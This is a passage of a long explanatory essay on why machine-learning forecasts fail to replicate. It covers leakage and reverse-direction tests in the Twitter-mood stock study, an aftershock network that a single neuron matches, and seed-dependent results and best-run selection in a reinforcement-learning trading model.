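A correlation of 0.08 is only about the size of the random error in 174 days of data. But the false signal is present on each of the four days before a change, and a Granger test with four days of past data combines them. In this example, the four days together would explain about 7% of the variation that past prices leave unexplained. That is enough to produce a p-value below 0.05 in most samples of 174 days, even though the mood series has no real predictive power.

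So the centred window could have produced the original p-values, but there are two reasons to doubt that it did, at least in this simple form. First, if rising prices make people calmer, the false signal is negative, with low calm before a rise. Bollen and colleagues described the opposite, with Calm and the Dow moving in the same direction three days apart, although they did not publish the fitted coefficients, so readers cannot check the sign in their Granger tests. Second, when Lachanski and Pav applied centred windows with k = 1 and k = 10 to their rebuilt series, the p-values in the original study period went up, and the lowest was 0.156.

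The leak could not have raised the network's score directly, because the researchers said they did not use the rescaled series in the network. But it could have affected the choice of inputs, since the Granger tests singled out Calm and the three-day lag. A window from t − k to t would have prevented the leak.

Volodymyr Kuleshov, who had also failed to replicate the study, noticed another possible leak. The researchers scaled the network's inputs to between 0 and 1, apparently using the highest and lowest values of the whole period, including the test days. This made no difference for the Dow, because its highest and lowest closes both came before December, but outsiders cannot tell whether it affected the mood series.

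### Running the test backwards

If prices move mood, a test in the reverse direction might detect it and give a baseline for the claim that mood leads prices. Lachanski and Pav swapped the two series and tested whether adding past changes in the Dow improves a forecast of calmness based on past calmness. They handled weekends in two ways, dropping the weekend's mood or giving the last trading day the lowest mood from that day and the weekend. The table shows their p-values for the original window beside the original forward result.

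| Days of past data | Calm predicts Dow (original study) | Dow predicts calmness, weekends dropped | Dow predicts calmness, weekends merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.272 | 0.911 | 0.972 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.026 | 0.911 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.888 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.968 |
| 5 | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.519 |

With weekends dropped, testing whether the stock market predicts Twitter mood gives almost the same result as the famous test of whether mood predicts the market. Neither test is significant with one day of past data, and both are significant with two to five days. This evidence could therefore have been used to claim that the market predicts mood.

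The evidence in that paper would also have been weak. Merging the weekends makes the effect disappear, and in the extended window no p-value is below 0.098 under either rule. Lachanski and Pav report forty backward tests in all. Five have p-values below 0.05, compared with the two that chance alone would produce on average. Four of those five are in the table's third column and use mostly the same data.

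The weekend rule also matters in the forward direction, where the rebuilt series reached its p-value of 0.029 with weekends merged. Using the same tweets and the same index, a researcher who merged weekends could report that mood leads prices and not the reverse, while one who dropped them could report that prices lead mood.

Lachanski and Pav do not claim to have proved that reversed cause and effect produced the original result. They did not know k, and their own series showed no sign of the simple reaction in the derivation, so any reversal would have to be more complicated. They also could not recover the deleted tweets or run the original tool, GPOMS, which may have picked up something that their word counts missed. They consider this unlikely because their series resembles the published one. However, they chose the series for that resemblance, and similar curves can still differ in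 the small daily movements that matter for a forecast.

### What a reverse test can and cannot show

If prices predict mood as well as mood predicts prices, this weakens the claim that mood predicts prices but doesn't refute it, because each may influence the other. Falling prices may worry people, who may then sell.

A forecast that works in only one direction does not establish a cause either. Suppose a bank fails at noon. Share prices react within minutes, while people keep tweeting about it until the next evening. Past prices will then help to forecast mood even if no one on Twitter looks at share prices, because both respond to the same news and prices respond faster.

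Anticipation is the most awkward case because it can make the effect appear before its cause. Chen, Rogoff and Rossi (2010), in *Can Exchange Rates Forecast Commodity Prices?*, studied Australia, Canada, Chile, New Zealand and South Africa, which earn much of their export income from commodities such as metals and food. These countries are mostly too small to set world prices, so commodity prices should influence their currencies rather than the reverse. But in quarterly data, exchange rates predicted commodity prices both in the data used for fitting and in held-out tests, while commodity prices predicted exchange rates only in the data used for fitting.

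Their explanation is that currency traders look ahead. An earlier version of the paper, Chen, Rogoff and Rossi (2008), includes an extreme example, applied here to copper and the Chilean peso. A random number generator produces all future changes in the copper price, and traders have seen the list but an outside analyst has not. Because each change is random, past copper prices don't help the analyst predict the next one, but the peso does, since traders have already bought or sold it based on the changes they know are coming. The peso therefore predicts the copper price even though the copper price is what moves the peso. Similarly, even if a flawless test showed that Twitter mood predicts the Dow and not the reverse, the reason could be only that people were nervous about something they saw coming.

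The argument about anticipation is sound whether or not the exchange-rate finding holds, but the finding has not held up well. Bork, Rovira Kaltwasser and colleagues (2023) reran the analysis on the same data in *Exchange Rates do not Predict Commodity Prices*. The original routine gave significant held-out results in 13 of 15 comparisons (five countries, each with three baselines), but it contained a programming error that squared a number twice. Fixing the error left six significant results. Two of the three baselines ignored the tendency of commodity prices to keep moving in the same direction, so an exchange rate could beat them just by acting as a proxy for last quarter's price change. Against the one baseline that allowed for this tendency, only one result was significant, and it was no longer significant under a different test statistic.

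The reverse direction also had some significant results before the correction (five of fifteen) and none after it, so the original data showed little remaining difference between the directions. Data up to 2021 support the original claim better. Forecasts based on exchange rates beat the proper baseline in three of the five countries, while those based on commodity prices did so in one or none, depending on the test.

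The answer may also depend on how often one measures. Ferraro, Rogoff and Rossi (2015) found that commodity prices forecast exchange rates in daily data, but not in monthly or quarterly data. Bork and colleagues caution that daily prices recorded at different hours could be a serious problem in such a test. If one market's price is from the morning and the other's is from the evening, one series can seem to lead the other just because the two were recorded at different times.

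Timing could affect the Twitter study too. Its tweets were timestamped in Greenwich Mean Time, so if the researchers grouped them by that date, each day's mood included tweets from the three or four hours after the New York market closed. Those tweets could be reacting to that day's market, and a test that uses only past values, in either direction, would miss this same-day reaction.

### Social-media sentiment in recent tests

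Later studies have used far more tweets and longer periods. Michalak (2025), in *Affect Indicators for Stock Market Forecasting*, ran Granger tests in both directions between tweets about Apple and Amazon and the trading volume of their shares in 2016 and 2017. Most of the links ran from Twitter to volume. But for Apple, none of the nine significant links in the first half of 2016 ran both ways, while four of the seven in the first half of 2017 did. Testing only one of these periods would therefore have given a researcher a different view of which series leads than testing only the other. Adding sentiment to a neural network did not consistently improve its forecasts of closing prices.

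*Evaluating Stock Return Predictability Using Historical Prices and Twitter Sentiment* (2026), a small study in a student journal, tested forecasts of next-day returns for 25 American companies, with the data split chronologically. No model beat a forecast of zero return. A more flexible model had an average error of 2.04% with Twitter sentiment and 2.03% without it, compared with 1.97% for the zero forecast. The data cover only one year, so the study could have missed a small effect.

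In *Market Signals from Social Media*, Cookson, Lu and colleagues (2025) present the strongest recent evidence that social media carry some information about the market. They built daily measures of sentiment and attention from millions of posts on Twitter and two investor sites, StockTwits and Seeking Alpha, from 2013 to 2021. To avoid the kind of leak a centred window causes, they compared each company's score with its average in the previous calendar year. They also tested for prediction in both directions and found that past returns predicted sentiment, so the market did seem to move mood here. Sharp falls lowered sentiment, but sharp rises had no clear effect.

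Sentiment also predicted returns, but in the opposite direction to the 2010 claim. After days of high sentiment, the market tended to fall over the next twenty days, partly undoing the earlier rise. A trading strategy based on sentiment and attention together had a Sharpe ratio of 1.2, which would be respectable for a fund but is less than a sixth of the ratio that 86.7% accuracy implies.

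## Aftershock maps: a deep network against a single neuron

The Twitter study scored its forecasts on fifteen days. A well-known study of aftershocks, the smaller earthquakes that follow a large one, appeared to have plenty of data. In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018) trained a network on more than 131,000 pairs of a large earthquake and one of its aftershocks, and tested it on more than 30,000 others. The network located aftershocks much better than the usual stress calculation. Scientific American covered the study in *Artificial Intelligence Nails Predictions of Earthquake Aftershocks*, but the seismologists in the article were less confident than that headline suggests. Other researchers easily reproduced the network's score, but they also matched it with a single neuron.

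### One question for every cell

When a fault slips, it squeezes or stretches the surrounding rock, which changes the stress (force per unit area) there. DeVries and colleagues started from *slip models*, reconstructions of how far each part of a fault moved. They divided the rock around each fault into cubes 5 kilometres on a side, out to 100 kilometres from the fault and 50 kilometres deep, and calculated the change in stress at the centre of each cube. They counted a cube as positive if it had at least one aftershock in the following year.

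The network's twelve inputs were the absolute values of the six numbers that describe the stress change at a point, and the negatives of those absolute values. It did not receive the cell's position or any information about neighbouring cells. Six layers of fifty units, with 13,451 parameters, turned the inputs into a probability that the cell was positive. The researchers randomly assigned about three quarters of the earthquakes to training and kept the rest for testing.

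The network had an AUC of 0.849, compared with 0.583 for the *Coulomb failure stress change*, a standard estimate of whether an earthquake has pushed nearby faults closer to slipping.

The *AUC* is the share of pairs, each made up of one cell with aftershocks and one without, in which a model gives the higher probability to the cell with aftershocks. Ties count as half. For example, a network that gives 0.7 to the cell with aftershocks and 0.4 to the other has ranked that pair correctly. AUC stands for "area under the curve", because the same number is the area under a plot of correct alarms against false alarms. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network therefore ranked about 85 out of 100 pairs correctly, and the Coulomb calculation about 58.

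A map can have a high AUC and still give many false alarms when aftershocks are rare. Fewer than 2% of the training cells had aftershocks, and only 6% of the test cells that the network gave a probability above 0.5 had any. The AUC also rises when more of the pairs of cells being compared are easy to rank, such as a cell beside the fault and another 90 kilometres away. When the researchers left out cells more than 5 kilometres below the deepest slip, the network's AUC fell to 0.833.

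### Why 131,000 pairs are a small sample

The data came from 199 slip models of only 118 earthquakes, so about 88 earthquakes were in the training set and about 30 in the test set. Cells around one earthquake share its rupture, its region and any error in its slip model. If the slip model has the fault in the wrong place, the forecasts for thousands of cells go wrong together. The network's AUC also differed a lot between earthquakes. It was 0.956 for the 1995 Kobe earthquake but 0.765 for the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan.

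Many of the pairs were also repeats, because some earthquakes had several slip models and the same aftershocks were counted once for each model. When DeVries and colleagues kept one slip model per earthquake, the number of positive training cells fell from 85,850 to about 33,900.

A standard formula gives the effective sample size for data that come in groups:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of cases, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between two cases in the same group. Every case counts in full when ρ is 0, but only the number of groups counts when ρ is 1, because the cases in each group are then copies of each other.

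The 131,804 training pairs came from about 88 earthquakes, so m is about 1,498. DeVries and colleagues did not estimate ρ, but if it is 0.1, a fairly weak correlation, the effective sample size is 131,804 / (1 + 1,497 × 0.1), or about 875. With the same ρ, the test pairs are equivalent to about 300 independent cases. Both estimates are too high, because the formula assumes groups of equal size, but Chi-Chi had 1,321 positive cells and Kobe had 28.

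More rows would hardly help. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches a limit of 880, the number of groups divided by ρ. Smaller cells could multiply the rows a hundredfold, but only more earthquakes would raise that limit.

About thirty test earthquakes are enough to distinguish the network's AUC of 0.849 from 0.583, but not from 0.847. DeVries and colleagues' own results included AUCs of about 0.847 for two simple measures of the size of the stress change, the maximum change in shear stress and the von Mises yield criterion (a formula engineers use to predict when metal will deform). With the deep cells left out, both simple measures beat the network, 0.838 to 0.833.

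### The single neuron

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, replaced the network with *logistic regression*, a single neuron with an S-shaped curve that keeps its output between 0 and 1. *Nature* published the final version of their comment as *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*.

They first reran the original network and got an AUC of 0.85, as published. They then gave one neuron a single input, the sum of the absolute stress changes, and got 0.85 again. Their longer review, *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)*, also describes two smaller networks with the same score. The layout of each of these two networks determines how many adjustable numbers it has.

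| Predictor | Inputs | Adjustable numbers | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coulomb stress change | stress | none | 0.58 |
| Original network, six layers of 50 | 12 stress values | 13,451 | 0.85 |
| One layer of 30 units | 12 stress values | 421 | 0.85 |
| Two layers of 8 units | 12 stress values | 185 | 0.85 |
| One neuron | 1 stress measure | 2 | 0.85 |
| One neuron | distance and average slip | 3 | 0.86 |

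The last model does not use stress at all. Its formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d))

where r is the distance from the cell to the rupture and d is the average slip on the fault, both in metres. For an earthquake with one metre of slip, a cell 10 kilometres away gets 0.71 and a cell 50 kilometres away gets 0.33. The model gives more than 0.5 to every cell within about 24 kilometres.

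These values are higher than the real chances of an aftershock because the training data had equal numbers of positive and negative cells. After correcting for how rare positive cells were in the full data, a value of 0.71 corresponds to a chance of about 4%.

The average slip is the same for every cell around a given earthquake, so it only helps in comparisons between earthquakes. On any single map, the model ranks cells only by their distance from the fault. As Mignan (2019) points out in *Forecasting aftershocks*, seismologists have long known that aftershocks become sparser with distance. That rule alone did as well as the deep network.

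The choice of inputs helps to explain why. An earthquake raises the stress on some nearby faults and lowers it on others, and the Coulomb calculation depends on which. The network's inputs were only absolute values, which are large near the rupture in every direction and small far away. Mignan and Broccardo argue in their review that maps made from such inputs inevitably spread out evenly around the fault. DeVries and colleagues took the network's map as evidence against "stress shadows", places beside a fault where an earthquake lowers the stress and so should suppress aftershocks. The choice of inputs weakens that conclusion too, because it is hard to detect such places from values that don't show whether the stress rose or fell.

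The 0.86 comes from the same thirty or so test earthquakes, so it does not show that distance forecasts aftershocks better than stress does. Mignan and Broccardo give the weight on distance as −2.32 ± 0.02, but that margin is much too narrow if they calculated it as though the cells were independent.

### What the simpler model refutes

The signal in the original study was real. Mignan and Broccardo reproduced the score, and DeVries and colleagues had also run a control. For each of the 57 slip models in the test set, they scattered the positive cells at random 5,000 times and compared the network's AUC on the real map with its AUCs on the scattered maps. The average p-value was 0.026, and only four were above 0.1. But scattering the cells also removes their tendency to lie near the fault, so a ranking by distance should pass this control too, and the control can't show that the network had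 learned more than distance.

The single neuron's result shows that the score did not require a deep network. A little evidence still favors the deep network. DeVries and colleagues trained twenty more networks on data with one slip model per earthquake, and 18 of them scored higher than the two simple stress measures. That would be very unlikely by luck if the trials were independent. However, the number of positive training cells barely changed between versions of the data, which suggests that the same earthquakes stayed in training throughout and that the twenty results mostly repeat one comparison. The network may have a small advantage, but nobody has shown it on new earthquakes.

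In his 2019 reply to the comment in *Nature*, Brendan Meade, the original study's senior author, called the close match with a simpler model "a core result of our paper" (quoted in Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals*). He is right, since the 2018 abstract reports that three simple stress measures each explain more than 98% of the variation in the network's forecast, and the paper presents the network as a way of finding such measures.

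The abstract compares the network's accuracy only with the Coulomb calculation, so a reader would credit deep learning with a gain that one line of arithmetic also achieves. The case for the network as a tool of discovery is also weak, because earlier studies had already used shear stress and related measures. Mignan and Broccardo point out that in 2017 largely the same team had reached an AUC of about 0.85 with simple measures.

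Mignan also told Synced that the network was "significantly overfitting", but the test scores do not show this. An overfitted network should do worse than a simple model on held-out earthquakes, but this one did equally well.

### The complaint about leakage

Rajiv Shah, a data scientist, raised a separate objection in *Stand Up for Best Practices* (2019). He alleged leakage between the training and test data, and pointed out that the network had a much higher AUC on the test set than on the training set. His essay does not name the earthquakes involved, but related earthquakes in both sets could cause such a leak.

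DeVries and colleagues kept all slip models of one earthquake together in either the training set or the test set, but different earthquakes in the same place could still be split between the two. Their data include two great earthquakes near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, on 15 November 2006 and 13 January 2007. The study followed each for a year, so some of the same aftershocks could count for both. A random split that assigns three quarters of earthquakes to training would separate such a pair 37.5% of the time, and the network could then be tested on some of the aftershocks it had trained on.

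*Nature* told Shah in January 2019 that it saw no need for a correction, because the study was mainly about using machine learning to understand the natural world, not designing algorithms. DeVries and Meade wrote that they were earthquake scientists who had set out to gain insight into where aftershocks occur, and had done so. Neither response answers the objection, since the main evidence for that insight was the score on the test earthquakes.

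Even so, leakage probably explains little of that score. Shah's warning sign is weak, because leakage pulls the test score up towards the training score but gives no particular reason for it to go higher. With so few test earthquakes, the test score could be higher simply because the test set happened to be easy. More importantly, a neuron with two adjustable numbers had the same AUC, and it can memorise almost nothing about particular earthquakes. Any leakage would probably have helped the large network more, which makes its failure to beat the neuron more telling.

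### Perfect scores on two earthquakes

Weak baselines were common in this field. Mignan and Broccardo reviewed 77 articles on earthquake prediction with neural networks. Nearly all of them claimed success, but only 47% compared the network with any baseline, and most of those baselines were other machine-learning methods.

Some test sets were even smaller than the Twitter study's. Many of these articles use the *R-score*, which is the share of events that a model predicts minus the share of non-events for which it raises a false alarm. A perfect model scores 1 and a useless one about 0. One widely cited network scored 0 at magnitude 6 and 1 for earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, but its test set contained only two earthquakes in the larger category.

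To see how well a forecast could score by chance, Mignan and Broccardo simulated earthquake records with no warning signs before large events. They applied a simple rule based only on how often earthquakes of each size had occurred in the recent past. On sets of ten simulations, the rule's R-score ranged from about −0.4 to a perfect 1. A perfect score on so few cases is therefore no evidence that a network has found a warning sign.

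### Later networks against the standard model

For forecasts of when and where earthquakes will follow one another, the baseline to beat is the *epidemic-type aftershock sequence* model, or ETAS. Government agencies in several countries use it. In its simplest form, the expected rate of earthquakes at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ k(mⱼ) g(t − tⱼ)

The constant μ is a background rate, and every past earthquake j raises the rate above it. The size of the increase, k, grows with the magnitude mⱼ, and g makes it fade with time. Aftershocks can trigger more aftershocks, which is why the name refers to epidemics. A *neural point process* replaces some or all of this formula with a network that learns the rate from past events.

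In 2023, teams led by Dascher-Cousineau and Stockman each reported moderate improvements over a version of ETAS without locations. *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) made a broader comparison, testing five neural point processes on Californian earthquakes with the data split by date, and none outperformed ETAS. Earlier work had claimed success for all five in earthquake forecasting, but nobody had previously compared them with ETAS.

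The networks came closest to ETAS on timing, and some did slightly better than it in quiet periods, when the background rate drifts but ETAS treats it as constant. They did worst during large sequences, when forecasts matter most. Two of them could simulate whole days of earthquakes, so Stockman and colleagues checked whether the real daily count fell within the forecast range. Across California, ETAS passed this check on 95.8% of days and the two networks on about 86%. On a detailed catalogue from one fault zone, one of the networks passed on only 0.5% of days, against 88.3% for ETAS.

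The comparison does not show that neural networks are unsuited to the task, because the five tested had less information than ETAS. None used the magnitudes of past earthquakes, and some used only the last twenty events.

The study also describes leakage in an earlier benchmark by Chen, Amos and Nickel (2021), which several later networks used. That benchmark cut Japan's earthquake record into month-long pieces and assigned them alternately to training and testing. A network could therefore train on aftershocks from the month after a test period and learn about the test-period earthquakes that triggered them. The benchmark also dropped the months around the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake of 2011 as outliers, although the networks later did worst on large sequences.

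Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, giving a neural network the output of ETAS as one of its inputs. They trained it on the earlier part of an Italian sequence from 2016 and 2017, tested it on the later part, and repeated the training from different random starting weights. When the input also included small earthquakes, the network forecast the timing of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more better than ETAS did. The advantage shrank or disappeared without the small earthquakes, and the network did not forecast magnitudes any better.

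The combined model forecast timing better than ETAS for 55% to 58% of the earthquakes in three test periods. One of these results has a p-value below one in a million, but Xiong and colleagues warn against taking it at face value because earthquakes in a sequence are not independent and they had picked settings that performed well. All three test periods also come from the same sequence. Five Californian catalogues provide better evidence. On these, the combined model again had the best timing scores when it could use the smaller earthquakes.

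In *PISAS v1.0* (2026), D'Alessandro forecasts how many aftershocks will follow a large earthquake within thirty days, and counts each sequence as one case. He grouped related events and removed unsuitable sequences, which reduced a catalogue of 368,076 earthquakes to 175 cases. He set aside those from 2020 to 2025, probably about forty, for a final test. On these, the neural network's typical error was 5.0% smaller than that of a straight-line model that used only the main earthquake's magnitude.

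## One trading model trained a hundred times: how much depends on the seed

Mignan and Broccardo reran the aftershock network and got its published score. A trading network from 2026 was far less steady. Five training runs with the same code, data and seed finished anywhere from 83 percentage points behind a market benchmark to 307 points ahead of it. *Beyond Model Capacity*, the paper that describes these runs, also reports results for a hundred different seeds, so it shows unusually directly how much a score can depend on the training run.

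### A hundred networks from one recipe

The network manages a portfolio of Taiwanese shares. Each day it receives 70 numbers about each of 103 companies for each of the previous 20 days, and it gives every company a weight. The program keeps the 15 largest weights, rescales them to add up to one and invests all the money accordingly. (Inside, the network is a *mixture of experts*, made of six smaller networks of which four work on any one input. The researchers expect an ordinary network to behave the same way, but did not train one.)

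They trained it with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. The network tries portfolios, with some random noise in its choices, because it has no correct portfolio to copy. PPO then raises the probability of choices that earned more than expected, while limiting how far any one update can change the network. The reward is the portfolio's return after trading costs, compared with the average return of all 103 shares.

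The researchers trained all 100 networks from scratch under the same protocol, using prices from 2016 to 2021 for training and from 2022 to 2024 for validation. They then scored the networks on 345 days from 2 January 2025 to 9 July 2026 and compared them with three simple baselines.

| Strategy | Return after costs | Beat buy-and-hold |
|---|---|---|
| Buy all 103 shares and hold them | +240.1% | – |
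| The 100 trained networks (median) | +189.7% | 29 of 100 |
| 200 random portfolios that trade as often (median) | +189.1% | 23 of 200 |
| The 15 shares with the highest 60-day return | +308.4% | yes |

The typical network did about as well as random picks. A randomly chosen trained network had a higher return before costs than a random portfolio 52% of the time, with a 95% interval of 44% to 60%. The networks may have a small advantage, but the data do not establish one.

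When the researchers trained the same network design to imitate the rule in the last row, 25 of 32 runs beat buy-and-hold. This suggests that the original runs did poorly because of the training method, not the size of the network. It isn't evidence that the network can forecast the market, because the researchers chose the rule knowing it had worked in this window.

All the returns in the table are too high because the 103 companies all kept trading from 2016 to 2026, and the researchers added 38 of them to their list between April and June 2026, inside the test window. This affects comparisons between strategies less, since every strategy used the same list. The conclusions were the same for the 65 companies already on the list before the window opened.

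A researcher who trained only one network would have had a 29% chance of being able to announce that it beat the market.

### One seed, five results

The researchers trained one configuration five times with the same seed on the same device. Test excess return (the return minus the benchmark's) ranged from −83.1% to +306.7%.

They put the spread of the five same-seed runs at 70% of the range across all 100 seeds. That can't be right if the range includes the two most extreme seeds, which returned +1,128% and +2,222% and are 1,094 points apart. The figure may leave them out, or it may mean that 70% of the runs fell between the lowest and highest same-seed results. Either way, fixing the seed seems to have steadied the result very little. Five runs with different seeds would have covered about as much, because the interval between the lowest and highest of five independent draws contains, on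 average, two thirds of their distribution, whatever its shape.

Two runs with the same seed started from identical weights, but the graphics processor could still do the arithmetic in a different order, which changes the rounding.

*Mojo* (2026), a paper promoting a programming language for finance, explains that in some operations each part of the chip adds its share of a sum to a common total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on scheduling that the programmer cannot see. Some software also chooses automatically among several methods for the same calculation, which *Reproducible by Seed?* lists as another source of differences. However, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), matrix multiplication usually gives the same answer each time on one device, though two models of chip may use different methods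 and round differently. *OPEN-1B* (2026) therefore separates *determinism*, the same result every time on one machine, from the stricter property of the same result on all machines.

These differences are tiny, so something has to magnify them. Suppose the network's scores for the 15th and 16th shares are 0.4173052 and 0.4173051. A change in the last digit can swap them, so the portfolio holds a different company with a different return, and PPO trains on that return. The shares this network picks therefore determine what it learns from next, whereas a network that classifies photographs trains on the same photographs even after its weights shift slightly. Training lasts 1,200 rounds, so a small difference has plenty of time to grow. The researchers propose this mechanism but did not measure it.

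Compounding further magnifies the differences between networks. Among those trained by imitation, pairs that started with the same weights had an average of 13.67 of their 15 shares in common each day, yet their test returns differed by as much as 311 points. An 18-month return is an imprecise way to compare two portfolios because one or two shares that multiply in value can determine the result.

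### What averaging over seeds removes

A simple model separates the kinds of luck in a score:

score = true level + seed effect + test-sample effect + evaluation noise

The true level is the average over all seeds and all test periods. The seed effect is how much better or worse this training run is than the average run, and here it includes any difference due to the order of arithmetic. The test-sample effect is how easy this test is for all runs. Evaluation noise is any change in the score when the same trained network repeats the same test. It is zero for a network that always gives the same forecast for the same inputs.

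If these effects are independent, the average score of n runs on one test has the variance

σ²(seed)/n + σ²(test) + σ²(noise)/n

Averaging n runs divides the seed part by n, and also the noise part if each run has its own evaluation. Averaging doesn't reduce the middle term, because all the runs share the same test.

In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) measured all of these parts in a small game where a network must find a red ball on a grid. The experiment compared a network with memory to one without, using 30 seeds for each, 64 test maps and three extra evaluations of every trained network. A map corresponds to a test day in a market study. The published variances for the network without memory give the following standard deviations, in percentage points of success.

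| Source of luck | One run | Average of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 5.7 | 0.6 |
| Particular seeds suiting particular maps | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Evaluation noise | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Choice of 64 maps | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| All together | 8.3 | 3.8 |

With a hundred runs, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the maps. Even with infinitely many seeds, the 95% margin of error for the success rate on new maps would be about ±7.4 points. Reducing that to ±5 points would take about 140 maps.

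The same limit applies to the hundred trading networks. On each test day, the researchers compared how a network ranked the 103 shares with how the shares then performed. The average correlation was +0.0043, and it was positive for 66 of the 100 seeds. Treating the seeds as independent cases gives p = 0.00018, but the researchers reject that test because all the seeds were tested on the same days. The effective sample size is closer to the number of days than to the number of seeds. Over 345 days, chance alone gives the average correlation a standard error of about 0.0054, which is larger than the correlation.

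Scoring the networks on other periods shows how much the choice of test period matters. These figures are for the networks as they stood at the end of training, so the count for the test window is 18, compared with 29 for the versions chosen by validation score.

| Period | Buy-and-hold | Networks that beat it | Median network against buy-and-hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −13.0% | 42 of 100 | −3.9 points |
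| 2023 | +56.4% | 21 of 100 | −20.6 points |
| 2024 | +32.9% | 14 of 100 | −27.1 points |
| January 2025 to July 2026 | +240.1% | 18 of 100 | −96.3 points |

The share of winners varies threefold between periods, although each row uses the same hundred networks. Someone who tested the networks only on 2022 might have called the method nearly as good as the market.

### The best of a hundred runs

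Researchers have known for years that results can depend on the random seed. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, studied this effect in computer vision, where reporting a single run had become common practice. Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) wrote that a proper comparison needs many trials, which are too expensive to run, so people take shortcuts. A single run is at least a random draw if nobody chose it for its result, but the best of many runs overstates how well the model typically performs.

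Suppose scores follow a normal distribution across seeds. Let Φ(x) be the chance that one run scores less than x standard deviations above the mean. The chance that all n runs score below that level is Φ(x)ⁿ, so the median best score is at the x where Φ(x)ⁿ equals one half. For ten runs, Φ(x) must be 0.933, so x is 1.50. For a hundred runs, it must be 0.993, so x is 2.46. The average best score is slightly higher, at 1.54 for ten runs and 2.51 for a hundred.

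Suppose a network has learned nothing, so its true direction accuracy is 50%, and its score on a 100-day test varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points.

| Runs tried | Best run, in standard deviations above the mean | Average accuracy of the best run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 53.4% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 56.2% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 60.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 63.0% |

Coin flips would predict at least 60 of 100 days correctly only 2.8% of the time, so the best of a hundred useless networks would look statistically significant. Choosing the best of seven mood sets, as in the Twitter study, works the same way. A reader who sees only the 60% can't tell that there were 99 other runs.

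Reporting only the best run can mislead more with real scores than with normally distributed ones. These trading returns have a long upper tail, so anyone who published only the best of the hundred networks would have reported a return of +2,222%, more than nine times that of buy-and-hold, even though the typical network returned less than buy-and-hold.

Tuning a model can also introduce selection. In the trading study, researchers varied eight training settings one at a time, trained five networks per variant and adopted the variant with the best validation score, which beat the original settings by 13.4 points. As a control, they trained five more networks with the original settings, and this alone reproduced 8.2 of the 13.4 points. They then trained 100 networks with the winning variant. Tuning did help on the validation years, where the median excess return was 13.3%, up from 6.0%. But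 in the test window, 35 of the 100 networks beat buy-and-hold, compared with 29 before, a difference that chance easily explains (p = 0.36).

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, argues that the seed is a setting like any other and that people should optimise it. This is legitimate if they choose the seed using only validation data, since the winner's test score is then a fair one. In the trading study, however, doing well in one period was at best a weak sign that a seed would do well in the next. With the original settings, 13 of the 25 networks with the best validation scores beat a benchmark in the test window, compared with 35 of all 100. With the tuned settings, only 9 of the top 25 beat it, and the correlation between validation and test scores fell from 0.25 to 0.02.

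### Why some models barely depend on the seed

Seed variance ranges from negligible to larger than any effect under study. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, researchers adapted a large language model to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration with three seeds, which scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. Sampling error from the choice of questions was ±3.4 points, and the researchers estimated that variation from training was about twice as large. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst seeds exceeded every difference between training recipes that they had been interpreting, and they withdrew five conclusions.

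But three runs are too few to measure the spread well. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7.

In *TinyCast* (Steinhauser, 2026), by contrast, the seed made very little difference. TinyCast is a small forecasting network, with 146,505 adjustable numbers, trained on a large collection of time series from many fields. Its average error over 97 test settings was about 0.774 times that of a simple seasonal baseline, and three seeds differed by only 0.0009. Removing one component raised the error by 0.0071, about eight times the spread between seeds. But that effect was not clearly different from zero when Steinhauser allowed for the choice of test settings, so the component's apparent benefit could still be due to which settings were tested.

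*A Study on the Stability of Neural Network Climate Prediction Models* (2026) is closer to the small-sample forecasts in this field. Its network predicts July rainfall along the middle and lower Yangtze from sea temperatures the previous winter. The data contain one case a year for 71 years, 45 for training and 26 for testing. Over 30 runs, the correlation between forecast and actual rainfall in the test years averaged 0.32, with a standard deviation of 0.16. A single run could easily suggest that winter sea temperatures don't predict summer rainfall at all or that they predict it rather well.

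These models differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but several plausible ones stand out:

- **Data for each adjustable number.** With 45 years of rain, many different sets of weights fit about equally well, and the starting weights help to decide which one training reaches. In the rainfall study, a larger network was less stable on the test years than a small one. Starting from weights a tenth of the usual size made the forecasts much steadier.
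- **Averaging inside the method.** TinyCast's weights are the average of eight versions saved late in training, which removes much of the jitter before anyone compares seeds. Its score is also an average over 97 settings.
- **Hard cut-offs.** The Greek model had plenty of training data, about 59,000 worked examples. But in the poor run it failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, against 10% and 3% in the others, and the scoring depended on that form. The length and language of its reasoning hardly changed between seeds. In the game study, evaluation noise made up 16% of the variance between seeds in the memory network's success rate, but 76% for a yes-or-no verdict on whether it had "acquired" the task. Replaying the same networks changed that verdict for 8 of 30.
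- **Feedback.** The trading network's choices affect its later training data, so early differences can grow.

A trading network picks a fixed number of shares, learns from its own choices and has few independent market periods to learn from, so its score is unlikely to be stable across seeds.

### Reporting every run

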